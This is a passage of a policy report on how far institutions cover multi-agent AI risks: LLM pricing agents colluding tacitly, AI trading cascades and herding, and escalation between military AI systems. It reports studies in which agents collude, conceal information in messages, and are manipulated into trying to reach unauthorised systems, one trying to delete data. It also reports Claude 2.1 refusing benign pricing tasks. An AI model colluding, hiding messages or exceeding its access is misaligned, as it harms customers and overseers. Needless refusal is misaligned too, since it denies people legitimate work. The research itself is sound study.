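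In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated their main experiment with GPT-5.2, using the wording that had produced the highest prices. The profit gain was about 0.43, lower than GPT-4's with the same wording but still well above the competitive level. Automatic tuning may strengthen collusion. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the guidance that two competing agents shared. The agents became better at tacit collusion, even in markets they had not seen. This resembles a software vendor tuning one product for clients who compete with each other. A firm that tunes only its own prompt has a different incentive, because when Fish and colleagues gave two rivals different instructions, the one reminded about undercutting charged less and earned more.

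### Does variety protect customers?

Nearly all the early experiments had a program compete with a copy of itself. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that differ from each other. They used a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, for most of the work and checked some results with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The table gives average prices relative to the competitive level.

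| Two sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one caring only about immediate profit | +10% | +36% |
| Only one can see its rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |

Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program also prevented stable collusion, because the Q-learning program did not respond to the language model's attempts to hold prices steady. Pairing a large language model with a smaller one made little difference (+21%), because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one.

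Differences between the agents weakened collusion, removing more than half of the excess price with DeepSeek but only between a quarter and two-fifths of it with GPT-5-mini. This protection may shrink further if stronger models are better at coordinating with unfamiliar rivals.

Prices also varied with the number of sellers. Three DeepSeek agents charged 36% above the competitive level, even more than two did. Four charged 11% above it, and five charged 3% above it, though their prices never settled. These figures probably make the larger markets look more competitive than they were, because Keppo and colleagues compared all of them with the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47. In a four-seller version of what appears to be the same market, the competitive price is about 1.33, so the four agents' average price of 1.63 would be about 23% above it.

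The 1.33 comes from Lee (2026), *Who Leads and Who Collects*, an October study with less reassuring results. Lee took the cheapest model from each of four providers, set its reasoning to the lowest level, and ran four-seller markets with different mixes of these models. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. For GPT it was −0.15, but customers did not benefit, because the GPT agents' prices had drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying.

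Mixing Claude and Gemini gave a profit gain of 0.92, higher than either model reached alone. Mixing all four models gave 0.02. Neither difference is statistically significant after correction for the number of mixtures Lee compared, so it would be rash to conclude that variety helps or hurts. The evidence for differences between the individual models is much stronger. A regulator assessing whether a market is at risk would need to know which models the sellers use, not just the number of vendors.

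Unlike the Q-learning programs, Lee's agents usually didn't punish undercutting, a difference that matters for the law. After the first 30 periods, Claude and Gemini responded to a new undercut with their own price cut only about one time in five. A seller that dropped its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at the monopoly level would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, usually without being punished. Fish and colleagues found only weak retaliation. Even with the wording that produced the highest prices, a ten-cent cut by one agent was associated with a cut of about one cent by the other in the next period.

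Calvano and colleagues use "collusion" only for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments, and much of what these language models do may not meet that definition. Customers pay the high price either way, but the distinction affects the remedy. A ban on programs that punish price cuts, along the lines Harrington proposed, could miss agents that never try to undercut. However, a single rival willing to cut its prices might end the high prices in such a market quite easily.

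Replacing one of the agents after collusion has begun may do little to stop it. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that LLM agents kept colluding after the reward for it had stopped, even when they knew it had stopped. When a new agent replaced one of the pair while collusion was still rewarded, the two colluded again, even if the new agent ran on a different model. With two of the three models tested, this happened faster than between two fresh agents. Collusion carried over through the remaining agent's memory, so an authority that ordered a firm to switch models might also have to order it to delete the old agent's records.

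### Who does this research

Most of this research comes from university economists. Calvano and his co-authors worked at Bologna, the Toulouse School of Economics and the European University Institute, and they acknowledge funding only from the Toulouse school's Digital Chair. Assad and colleagues, who wrote the petrol study, have posts at institutions including Queen's University in Canada, University College London and IESE Business School, according to the study's index entry. Keppo's team is at the National University of Singapore and Boston University, and Lee is at Pusan National University in South Korea.

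Computer scientists have joined this research since language models arrived. Fish is at Harvard's engineering school, Gonczarowski belongs to both the economics and computer science departments there, and Shorrer is an economist at Penn State. Their funding is unusually mixed and includes the US National Science Foundation, the United States-Israel Binational Science Foundation, several Harvard funds, Anthropic, and research programmes at OpenAI and Google. A few studies are by people in industry. Tian works at Sakana AI in Tokyo, and Jain and Kiran are engineers at Walmart and PayPal who wrote in a personal capacity.

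AI developers have therefore given some support, but the main findings don't seem to have depended on money from alignment funders. The basic result, the field evidence and the criticism of both came from ordinary academic economics. This work reaches the authorities without help from AI safety organisations. The CMA cites most of it, and Fish and colleagues presented theirs in a seminar series run by the European Commission's competition department.

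AI safety researchers have contributed more on hidden communication and on teams of agents. Hammond, the lead author of the report on multi-agent risks, also co-authored the experiment in which agents concealed information in a message about the weather. *Colosseum* (2026) is about auditing for collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate, a problem competition economists have little reason to study.

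The weight w on outside research into whether and when pricing agents collude should therefore be high, probably nearer 0.5 than 0.01. Another laboratory demonstration that a model sets prices too high would add little, and economists are likely to produce one anyway.

### What the experiments seldom test

In these experiments, researchers mostly use existing language models without modifying them. They change the model's instructions, its rivals or the information it can see, and observe the resulting prices. They rarely try to train a general-purpose agent not to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) shows that researchers have begun to work on prevention, but most of the evidence so far concerns prompts, and it is contradictory.

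Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion without explaining how. Prices set by two patient agents fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, which left the sellers with almost no profit. In *Institutional AI*, agents based on GPT-5 Mini and two other models chose quantities instead of prices. A ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion in that experiment, but an outside system that enforced the rules did. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the type of market may not fully explain the different results. Even so, instructions with such inconsistent effects are a poor basis for regulation.

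Firms also have little reason to add such an instruction, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that an authority could check whether they had. Training the model itself would avoid much of this problem, because one developer's model may set prices for thousands of firms. But the training could easily make a model refuse pricing tasks that involve no collusion. When Fish and colleagues tested older models on a market with only one seller, Claude 2.1 abandoned two of its three runs. In one refusal it said that its advice might manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers.

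A useful test would train an agent in one kind of market and try it in others. An agent that had learned to compete on price could be tested in auctions, where Fish and colleagues found that wording alone decided whether bidders held back, and then in settings where it could bid for contracts or divide up territories with a rival. To pass, it would have to keep making normal profits and still cooperate where cooperation is legitimate, such as when two companies agree on a delivery schedule. The test would also have to vary the agent's opponents, as would any test for certifying pricing programs.

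It would help to know why models tend to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues could not identify what in the models' training causes this, and they point out that tracing a model's behaviour to particular training documents is an unsolved problem. They suggest that models might learn the behaviour from published work on antitrust, including their own paper. Economists can supply the markets and measurements for this research, but few train language models. Early studies could use open models at modest cost, but testing the models that firms are most likely to buy would need the cooperation of the companies that train them.

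## How far do financial safeguards cover cascades among AI trading agents?

A trading cascade is a price fall in which each automated sale triggers further automated sales. US exchanges introduced rules to halt trading after the crash of October 1987, and regulators strengthened them after 6 May 2010, when fairly simple trading programs produced the best-documented cascade so far. These safeguards mostly respond to prices and orders, so they work without proof of agreement or intent to harm. That puts financial regulators in a stronger position than competition authorities, at least for sudden crashes. But the safeguards' designers had much simpler programs in mind than LLM agents.

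### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of the summary of their joint report.

Share prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 2.5%. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders' standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by mid-afternoon, so a large sale would move the price much more than usual.

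At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. When the company had sold a similar amount before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

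The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders and other intermediaries. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade rapidly and rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. In the same few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts. This trading raised the volume, and the fund's program sold faster because it set its pace by volume.

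A simplified model shows how the two kinds of program could reinforce each other. Suppose each contract the fund sells leads to m contracts of trading in total, as fast traders pass it on, and everyone else trades B contracts a minute. Then

fund's sales next minute = 0.09 × (B + m × fund's sales this minute)

If each contract changes hands only once (m = 1), the fund's sales settle at about 10% of B. If m is 5, they settle at about 16%. If m is above roughly 11, they keep growing until the fund has nothing left to sell. The fund chose the 9% and the fast traders' habits determined m, so neither the fund nor the traders could have found the danger by examining only their own programs.

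By 2:45 few other buyers were left, and the high-frequency traders were buying and reselling contracts among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. In 14 seconds these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Standing offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%. This brought the E-mini's loss to more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

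At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard was designed for stop orders, which tell a broker to sell once the price falls to a set level. One such sale can push the price low enough to trigger another. The exchange paused trading if a chain of these orders would move the price by more than six index points, a little over half a percent that afternoon. Traders could place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, as it does each morning.

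Prices steadied as soon as trading resumed and began to recover shortly after. The fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 or so over the next few minutes while prices were rising. This is fairly strong evidence that the size of the sale alone did not cause the crash.

Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many firms had systems that automatically stopped trading after a sharp price move, so that staff could check for bad data and decide whether it was safe to continue. The fall in the index set off many of these systems at about the same time. Some firms resumed with fewer offers, and a significant number left the market. Firms that normally fill small investors' orders themselves instead sent them to the exchanges, where there were hardly any buyers. For some orders to sell at any price, the only bids available were "stub quotes", placeholders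 as low as a penny that market makers post because they must always quote a price.

More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 still changed hands within 10% of their earlier price. But the exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from it. Each firm's pause was sensible for that firm, but together the pauses removed the buyers and made the fall in individual shares worse. The fall in the E-mini, by contrast, ended after a single pause at the exchange.

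Kirilenko and colleagues later examined every E-mini trade from that day and the three days before it. High-frequency traders' buying and selling had the same statistical relationship to price changes during the crash as on the earlier days. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The high-frequency programs were therefore behaving normally, so a test of any one of them would probably have found nothing wrong.

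### What each safeguard stops

Market-wide circuit breakers halt trading in all US shares after a large fall in an index. They did not trigger on 6 May 2010, because the Dow fell about 9% at its worst and the lowest threshold was 10%. Since 2013, a fall in the S&P 500 of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. The breakers halted US trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

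A trading halt gives people time to check their information and look for bargains, but traders who see one coming may rush to sell first. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had closed the market early on two days. Critics said it encouraged people to sell before the halt.

Price bands protect individual companies' shares. A few weeks after the flash crash, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. It later replaced this rule with bands that block trades at extreme prices. For most large companies, the band extends 5% on either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and it widens near the close. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

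The price bands should prevent trades at a penny, but they can cause problems when many shares move at once. On 24 August 2015 they led to nearly 1,300 trading pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds, but the repeated pauses made this very difficult.

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to the market to run automatic checks before an order reaches the exchange. The checks must block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes, such as one with an extra zero. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that lost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In its first case under the rule, the SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate checks.

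Checks of this kind are good at catching one firm's malfunction. The rule did not exist on 6 May 2010, and it does not cover futures. Even if it had applied, it would probably not have stopped the big sale of futures that day, because the fund could afford the trade and meant to make it.

EU rules regulate the design of the programs more closely. Since 2018, firms that trade by algorithm have had to test their programs before using them, check that they do not contribute to disorderly trading, and monitor them in real time. Firms also need a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The rules cover any program that decides the details of an order, such as its price or timing, with little or no human involvement, so they would also cover an LLM agent that traded by itself. Their main weakness is that a firm cannot test its program against its competitors' programs,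 because those are secret, even though the flash crash came from a combination of programs.

None of these safeguards depends on anyone's intentions or on what kind of program is trading. In 2015, five years after the flash crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao with placing large deceptive orders that they said had contributed to it. The pause in Chicago had ended the fall within seconds, before anyone knew he was involved.

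### Would the same safeguards work for LLM agents?

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her speech *Agents of change* (30 June 2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her main concern about trading was that agents might react in the same way to the same prompt or event and make a market fall worse, especially if they had drifted from their original goals.

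A circuit breaker or price band would still stop a sudden crash among LLM agents, since it responds only to the price. Slower crashes are harder to stop, and a cascade among language models might last hours or days because they often take several seconds or longer to reason through a decision. A share that fell by 1% every five minutes would never reach the edge of a 5% band. The first market-wide halt comes only after the index has lost 7% in a day, so a market that lost 3% a day for two weeks would never trigger one. Halts also do little to stop prices from climbing too high over months.

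The effect of a halt also depends on what the agents do during it. In 2010 people used the pauses to look for errors, and buyers came back once they decided that nothing terrible had happened. If most traders were copies of one language model, they might all read the same news about the halt and decide not to buy, leaving few buyers when trading resumed. This is speculative, but a regulator could study the problem in a simulation before it happened in a market.

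Breeden asked whether markets need something like a kill switch for AI, which could restrict or halt trading everywhere if defective models set off a crash. Such a switch would be difficult to design, because turning off every agent built on a faulty model could remove buyers along with sellers. Individual shares fell so far in 2010 partly because many firms' systems stopped trading at the same time. Regulators would also need to know which firms were using which models.

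She also raised the idea of building public policy objectives into the agents' own goals. An agent could, for example, give some weight to keeping the market orderly. But a firm whose agent gave up profit to steady the market would lose out to firms whose agents did not, so the idea would probably work only if regulators required it of every firm.

Breeden acknowledged that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and she thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, takes a similar view of human checks. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's recommendations on oversight.

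Those recommendations come from 12 practices that the FSB proposed on 10 June 2026 in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Four concern how a firm governs AI overall, such as the role of its board and who is responsible for what. The other eight concern particular uses of AI. They ask firms to assess the risks of each use, choose suitable models, look after their data, understand how a system reaches its results, monitor its performance, keep it under human oversight, protect it from cyberattacks and manage their dependence on outside suppliers.

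The final version came out on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that this version adds material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers, and that the practices remain voluntary. In one of DIGIT's case studies, a large life insurer found during testing that its AI agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

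The 12 practices are useful to a bank that wants to avoid accidents with its own agents, but they all cover what a single firm should do. According to the FSB's June text, responsible adoption by firms reduces the risk to the financial system as a whole. That is true of many risks, but responsible conduct by individual firms was not enough in 2010, when fast traders behaved as they did on any other day and other firms followed prudent procedures for stopping their systems. The practice on suppliers comes closest to addressing interaction, because it involves firms considering whether they depend on too few of them. However, a bank can find out how heavily it relies on one AI company but can't easily find out how many of its competitors rely on the same one.

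### Do language models herd?

Herding means copying other people's trades instead of acting on one's own information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd. They repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the people with agents based on four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

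Eight agents trade, one after another, an imaginary asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each gets a private hint about the value that is right 70% of the time, and everyone sees the earlier trades. A market maker, who cannot see the hints, sets the price at the asset's expected value given the trades so far. The price starts at 50. One purchase suggests that the buyer's hint pointed to 100 and raises the price to 70, and a second raises it to about 84.

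Herding is never profitable in this version. If the next agent after the two purchases has a bad hint, the purchases and the hint together imply an expected value of 70, which is less than the price, so the agent should sell. In a second version, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that any news has affected the asset, so it changes the price slowly. After two purchases the price is only about 58. The agent knows that there is news, and on the study's formulas should value the asset at about 69 even with a bad hint. It should therefore ignore the hint and buy, and so should any later agent with the same information.

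| Share of decisions that followed the private hint | Language models | Finance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Herding never pays | 61% | 46% |
| Herding can pay | 97% | 51% |

The models did not herd in either version. In the first, they ignored their hints in about 9% of decisions, but when they did, they traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

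The models' reasoning makes that conclusion less reassuring. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, they valued the asset at 70 or 30 based on the hint alone and ignored what other people's trades revealed. One agent with a bad hint bought at 15.52 because it put the value at 30, even though four of the six earlier decisions had been sales. In the second version, herding was the better choice in slightly more than a third of decisions, but the models never herded in those cases.

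Hansen and Lee then told the models when herding would be profitable. In the second version, the models now herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A trading firm would probably tune its agents to get that extra profit, so the low rate of herding among untuned models is weak evidence about the agents that firms would use.

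Another of their tests comes closer to Breeden's concern. The hints were colours, and the models did well when green meant good news and red meant bad. When Hansen and Lee swapped the two, the models made exactly the wrong trade in about a quarter of decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as it had before the swap. If many firms used a model with such a flaw, their agents could all make the same bad trade at once. This would not count as herding, because the agents would not be copying each other, but prices would move in much the same way.

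### When language models set the price

A later experiment found much less stable behaviour. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models from five providers in a market with six agents and 50 periods, also borrowed from an experiment with people. The agents do not trade. Each plays an adviser to a pension fund and forecasts the next price of an asset, and the forecasts determine how much the funds want to buy:

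price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the asset's average dividend, and 1.05 reflects the 5% interest that investors could earn on cash each period. A price of 60 is stable, because if everyone expects 60, the formula gives 60. But if everyone expects 200, the price is about 193, so an inflated forecast nearly comes true. Agents earn more when their forecasts are accurate, so an agent that thinks the others are too optimistic does best by forecasting a high price too.

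Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble only if the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's fundamental value of 60, for at least three periods in a row. Some advanced models kept the price near 60. Others produced bubbles much like those people produced in the original experiment.

The results were most erratic when different models shared a market. With the same mix of agents, prices could settle at 60 in one run and form repeated bubbles in another. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents came from models that produced bubbles on their own. Advanced models did not reliably calm these markets, and they tended to start following price trends when other agents did. Gemini 3 Flash seemed to do so by reasoning about what the other agents would expect, which increased its earnings and made prices more volatile.

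These findings conflict with Hansen and Lee's suggestion that AI could mean fewer bubbles. Much of the difference probably comes from how each experiment sets prices. Hansen and Lee's market maker calculates a sensible price after every trade, and each agent trades once before the round ends. In the other experiment, nobody corrects the price, and an error can compound for 50 periods. Real markets have some of both features, along with borrowed money and forced sales, which drive many crashes and are missing from both experiments. Both teams also used models well behind the best available in late 2026.

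The results for mixed markets also give reason to doubt that variety will keep AI agents safe. Differences between pricing agents weakened collusion in some experiments on goods markets, but in Saxena and colleagues' market, differences between agents made the outcome harder to predict. An authority that encouraged banks to buy from several AI companies might reduce the chance that one flaw would affect all the banks at once, but it could not count on steadier prices.

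### Trading programs that learn to collude

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied collusion among trading programs, a harm that doesn't involve a crash. They simulated programs that had private information about an asset and learned by trial and error, like the Q-learning sellers in goods markets. The programs learned to coordinate their trades and earned more than they would have under competition, without communicating or being told to collude.

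This happened in two ways. In fairly quiet markets, the programs learned to trade cautiously so that prices would not reveal their information too soon. If the price moved as though someone had traded more aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while, which made it unprofitable to abandon caution. In noisier markets, the programs could not tell who had done what, so this punishment was hard to learn. There they became cautious because a few unlucky early results had led them to avoid aggressive trading, and they all made this mistake because they all learned in the same way.

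Hansen and Lee point out that collusion requires coordination, while herding is uncoordinated imitation. Programs that are bad at herding could therefore still be good at colluding. Their collusion would harm the investors who trade with them and anyone who relies on market prices, which would reflect less of what the informed traders know.

None of the trading safeguards would catch collusion among AI trading agents, because prices never move suddenly and no order looks like a mistake. Regulators would have to use the laws against market manipulation, which in the United States generally require proof of intent. Financial regulators therefore have much the same difficulty with collusion as competition authorities do.

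### What central banks are doing about it

Central banks have started their own experiments. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) on 4 June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will have LLM agents manage investment portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. It will study how the agents interpret information, move money and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

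Breeden said the work was meant to show which aspects of an agent's design could drive herding, and that it could also test remedies. Because the project is about how investors divide up their money, it will probably reveal more about slow, correlated selling than about crashes that last seconds. That focus is sensible because existing trading halts are weakest against slow selling. The Bank of England has also run exercises in which financial firms respond to a crisis over several rounds as they learn what the others have done. Breeden wants AI to transform these exercises, perhaps with a "digital twin" of the financial system that simulates how its members affect one another.

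### Where coverage ends

The strongest safeguards belong to regulated exchanges, so they cover only what is traded there. Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many platforms in many countries. A platform can stop its own trading, but nobody can halt the whole market. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on China, prices dropped and platforms began automatically closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money. Those forced sales pushed prices down further, causing a cascade that did not depend on language models. The data firm CoinGlass counted about $19 billion of closed positions within a day.

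The safeguards have a less obvious gap for private investors who let an AI agent trade for them. Their brokers still have to check each order, and circuit breakers still apply to the shares they trade. But the duties to test programs fall mainly on professional firms, and a check on one small order cannot reveal that a million other customers' agents are about to place the same one. Small investors' automated orders contributed to the 2010 crash, when many of the trades at absurd prices came from small investors, including some who had left stop orders with their brokers.

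Agents may also deal with one another without an exchange. Breeden described efforts by technology firms, payment systems and merchants to let agents complete purchases on their own, for example by booking a holiday or refilling a fridge. She thought the biggest issues would be how users give consent, who pays when a transaction goes wrong, and how to stop each company from building a closed system. These questions mostly concern individual purchases. If thousands of purchasing agents reacted to a rumour of a shortage by buying at once, there would be no common price to trigger a trading halt and no operator with the power to impose one.

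Financial regulation does better overall than competition law on the four coverage questions. Authorities have a clear mandate over trading on regulated exchanges, though it is patchy in crypto markets and among agents that trade privately. They can use their main powers against crashes without proving intent or agreement, but they often need such proof to act against manipulation.

Financial authorities also study the mechanism themselves. Kirilenko and colleagues' research on the flash crash began at the CFTC, where all four had worked as employees or contractors, and the joint report drew on an early version of it. The Federal Reserve, the BIS and the Bank of England have continued this practice with their work on LLM agents. The CMA, by contrast, relies mostly on academics to explain how pricing programs learn to collude.

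Financial authorities have much less influence on how AI systems are built. EU testing rules can change a firm's trading program, but they do not apply to the company that trained the language model inside it. The FSB's practices are voluntary, and Breeden's suggestion about agents' goals is still a research question. Nobody in these institutions trains large language models, so they are badly placed to find out why copies of a model make the same mistake, or whether training could prevent it.

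Therefore, w is probably 0.5 or higher for sudden crashes on regulated exchanges, where an alignment funder could add very little. It is lower for slow, correlated selling by LLM agents, although it will rise if Project Logos and similar work continue. It is lowest for agents that trade with one another outside exchanges, where authorities have only begun to work out who would be responsible for failures.

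## What does arms control do about escalation between military AI systems?

When two sides' military systems start reacting to each other, nobody can pause both at once, as a stock exchange can pause trading. The nearest substitute is arms control, in which rival states agree to limit their weapons or how their forces behave. Diplomats have spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets by themselves once activated. Most of that work concerns the harm one weapon might do to the people it attacks, rather than escalation, which comes from each side's responses to the other.

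### How two defensive systems could start a war

In a hypothetical case, two rival countries patrol the same strait with armed drone boats. One country's boats move closer to get a better view. The other country's software classifies this as a possible attack and orders its missile boats to leave port, because they would be easy targets there. The first country's software treats the sudden departure as a sign of an attack, so it jams the other side's radar. Jamming often comes just before a strike, so the missile boats fire. Every move before the missile boats fired was meant defensively, and each system did what its owner wanted.

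People can stop such an escalation if they have time to doubt what they are seeing. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. He had minutes to decide, whereas two automated systems could exchange several moves in seconds.

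Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who studied the causes of war, modelled arms races with equations in which each side's weapons depend on the other's. A much simpler version for the strait would be

A's next move = a × B's last move

B's next move = b × A's last move

Here a number represents the force of each move, and a and b are how strongly each side reacts to the other. A full round multiplies the force by a × b, so the exchange dies out if that product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Suppose both programs try to match the other side's moves exactly but overestimate their force by 20%. Then a × b is 1.44, and after five rounds the moves are about six times as forceful as at the start. Leaders would have five days to telephone each other if each round took a day, but ten seconds if each round took two seconds.

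A program that overreacts by 20% is dangerous unless its opponent holds back enough (b below about 0.83). As with trading programs, designers can't find out whether the opponent will do so by testing the program alone. The equations leave out bluffing, fear and second thoughts, so they show how a spiral could happen but not how likely it is.

This kind of escalation differs from the harm a single weapon does by choosing a wrong target. If a drone mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, the fault is in the drone, and its makers can look for it by testing whether the drone recognizes other ambulances. In the strait, both systems might identify every vessel correctly and fire only at warships, with an officer approving each shot, and the two countries would still be fighting. Decision-support systems, which some armed forces use to recommend courses of action to commanders, can also contribute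 to escalation, though they never fire anything. A commander with ten seconds and one recommended option will probably accept it.

War games with human players provide a little evidence about escalation between military AI systems. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, had players act out a crisis in East Asia in which the countries relied heavily on autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. One game can't establish how often this would happen, but the escalation happened without anyone scripting a malfunction.

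### What the weapons talks regulate

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. States add protocols to it on particular weapons, such as landmines or blinding lasers. The newest protocol, on explosives left behind after a war, dates from 2003. Since 2017 a group of government experts has met under the convention to discuss whether autonomous weapons need new rules.

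The group's draft, the "rolling text", has five parts, which cover a working description of the weapons, how the law of war applies to them, prohibitions and regulations, other measures to help states obey that law, and accountability (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute).

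Much of the debate in 2025 was about definitions. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", while most states wanted to drop it, partly because keeping it might exclude weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore preferred to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Most others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" would narrow the rules too much. Bruun and colleagues think these disputes are about which weapons a future instrument should not cover.

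Most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about whether the law of war already requires such control and judgment. Austria and Pakistan said it does. The United States called them useful guidance but not an existing legal requirement. Support has grown for a two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and restrict all others.

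Very little of this would have helped in the strait, where both sides aimed at warships, and officers may have approved every shot. In missile defence, where seconds count, the appropriate degree of human control may be slight. Some proposed rules would reduce escalation as a side effect. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has long recommended limiting the time and area in which an autonomous weapon may operate. Such limits would give opposing systems fewer chances to meet. But none of the five parts is about how one side's systems react to the other's.

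### The review conference of November 2026

By the autumn of 2026, a large majority of countries wanted to start negotiating. In September 2025, 42 states had declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the group had grown to over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026, countries at the talks agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

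On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution calling on the convention's members to "advance to negotiations". It received 163 votes in favour, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. The vote was not binding, and the convention decides by consensus, so in practice any member can block a decision.

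Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, according to Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, in Inter Press Service's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they talked informally all week. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines.

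*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to two EU diplomats who spoke to Politico, the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, as Russia and the United States did. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Yet halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots still counted a clear majority of the convention's members in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

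The majority then gave up most of what it had asked for. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording as it changed:

| When | What states would do under the draft |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or only "consider and formulate", a protocol or some other instrument |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
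| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

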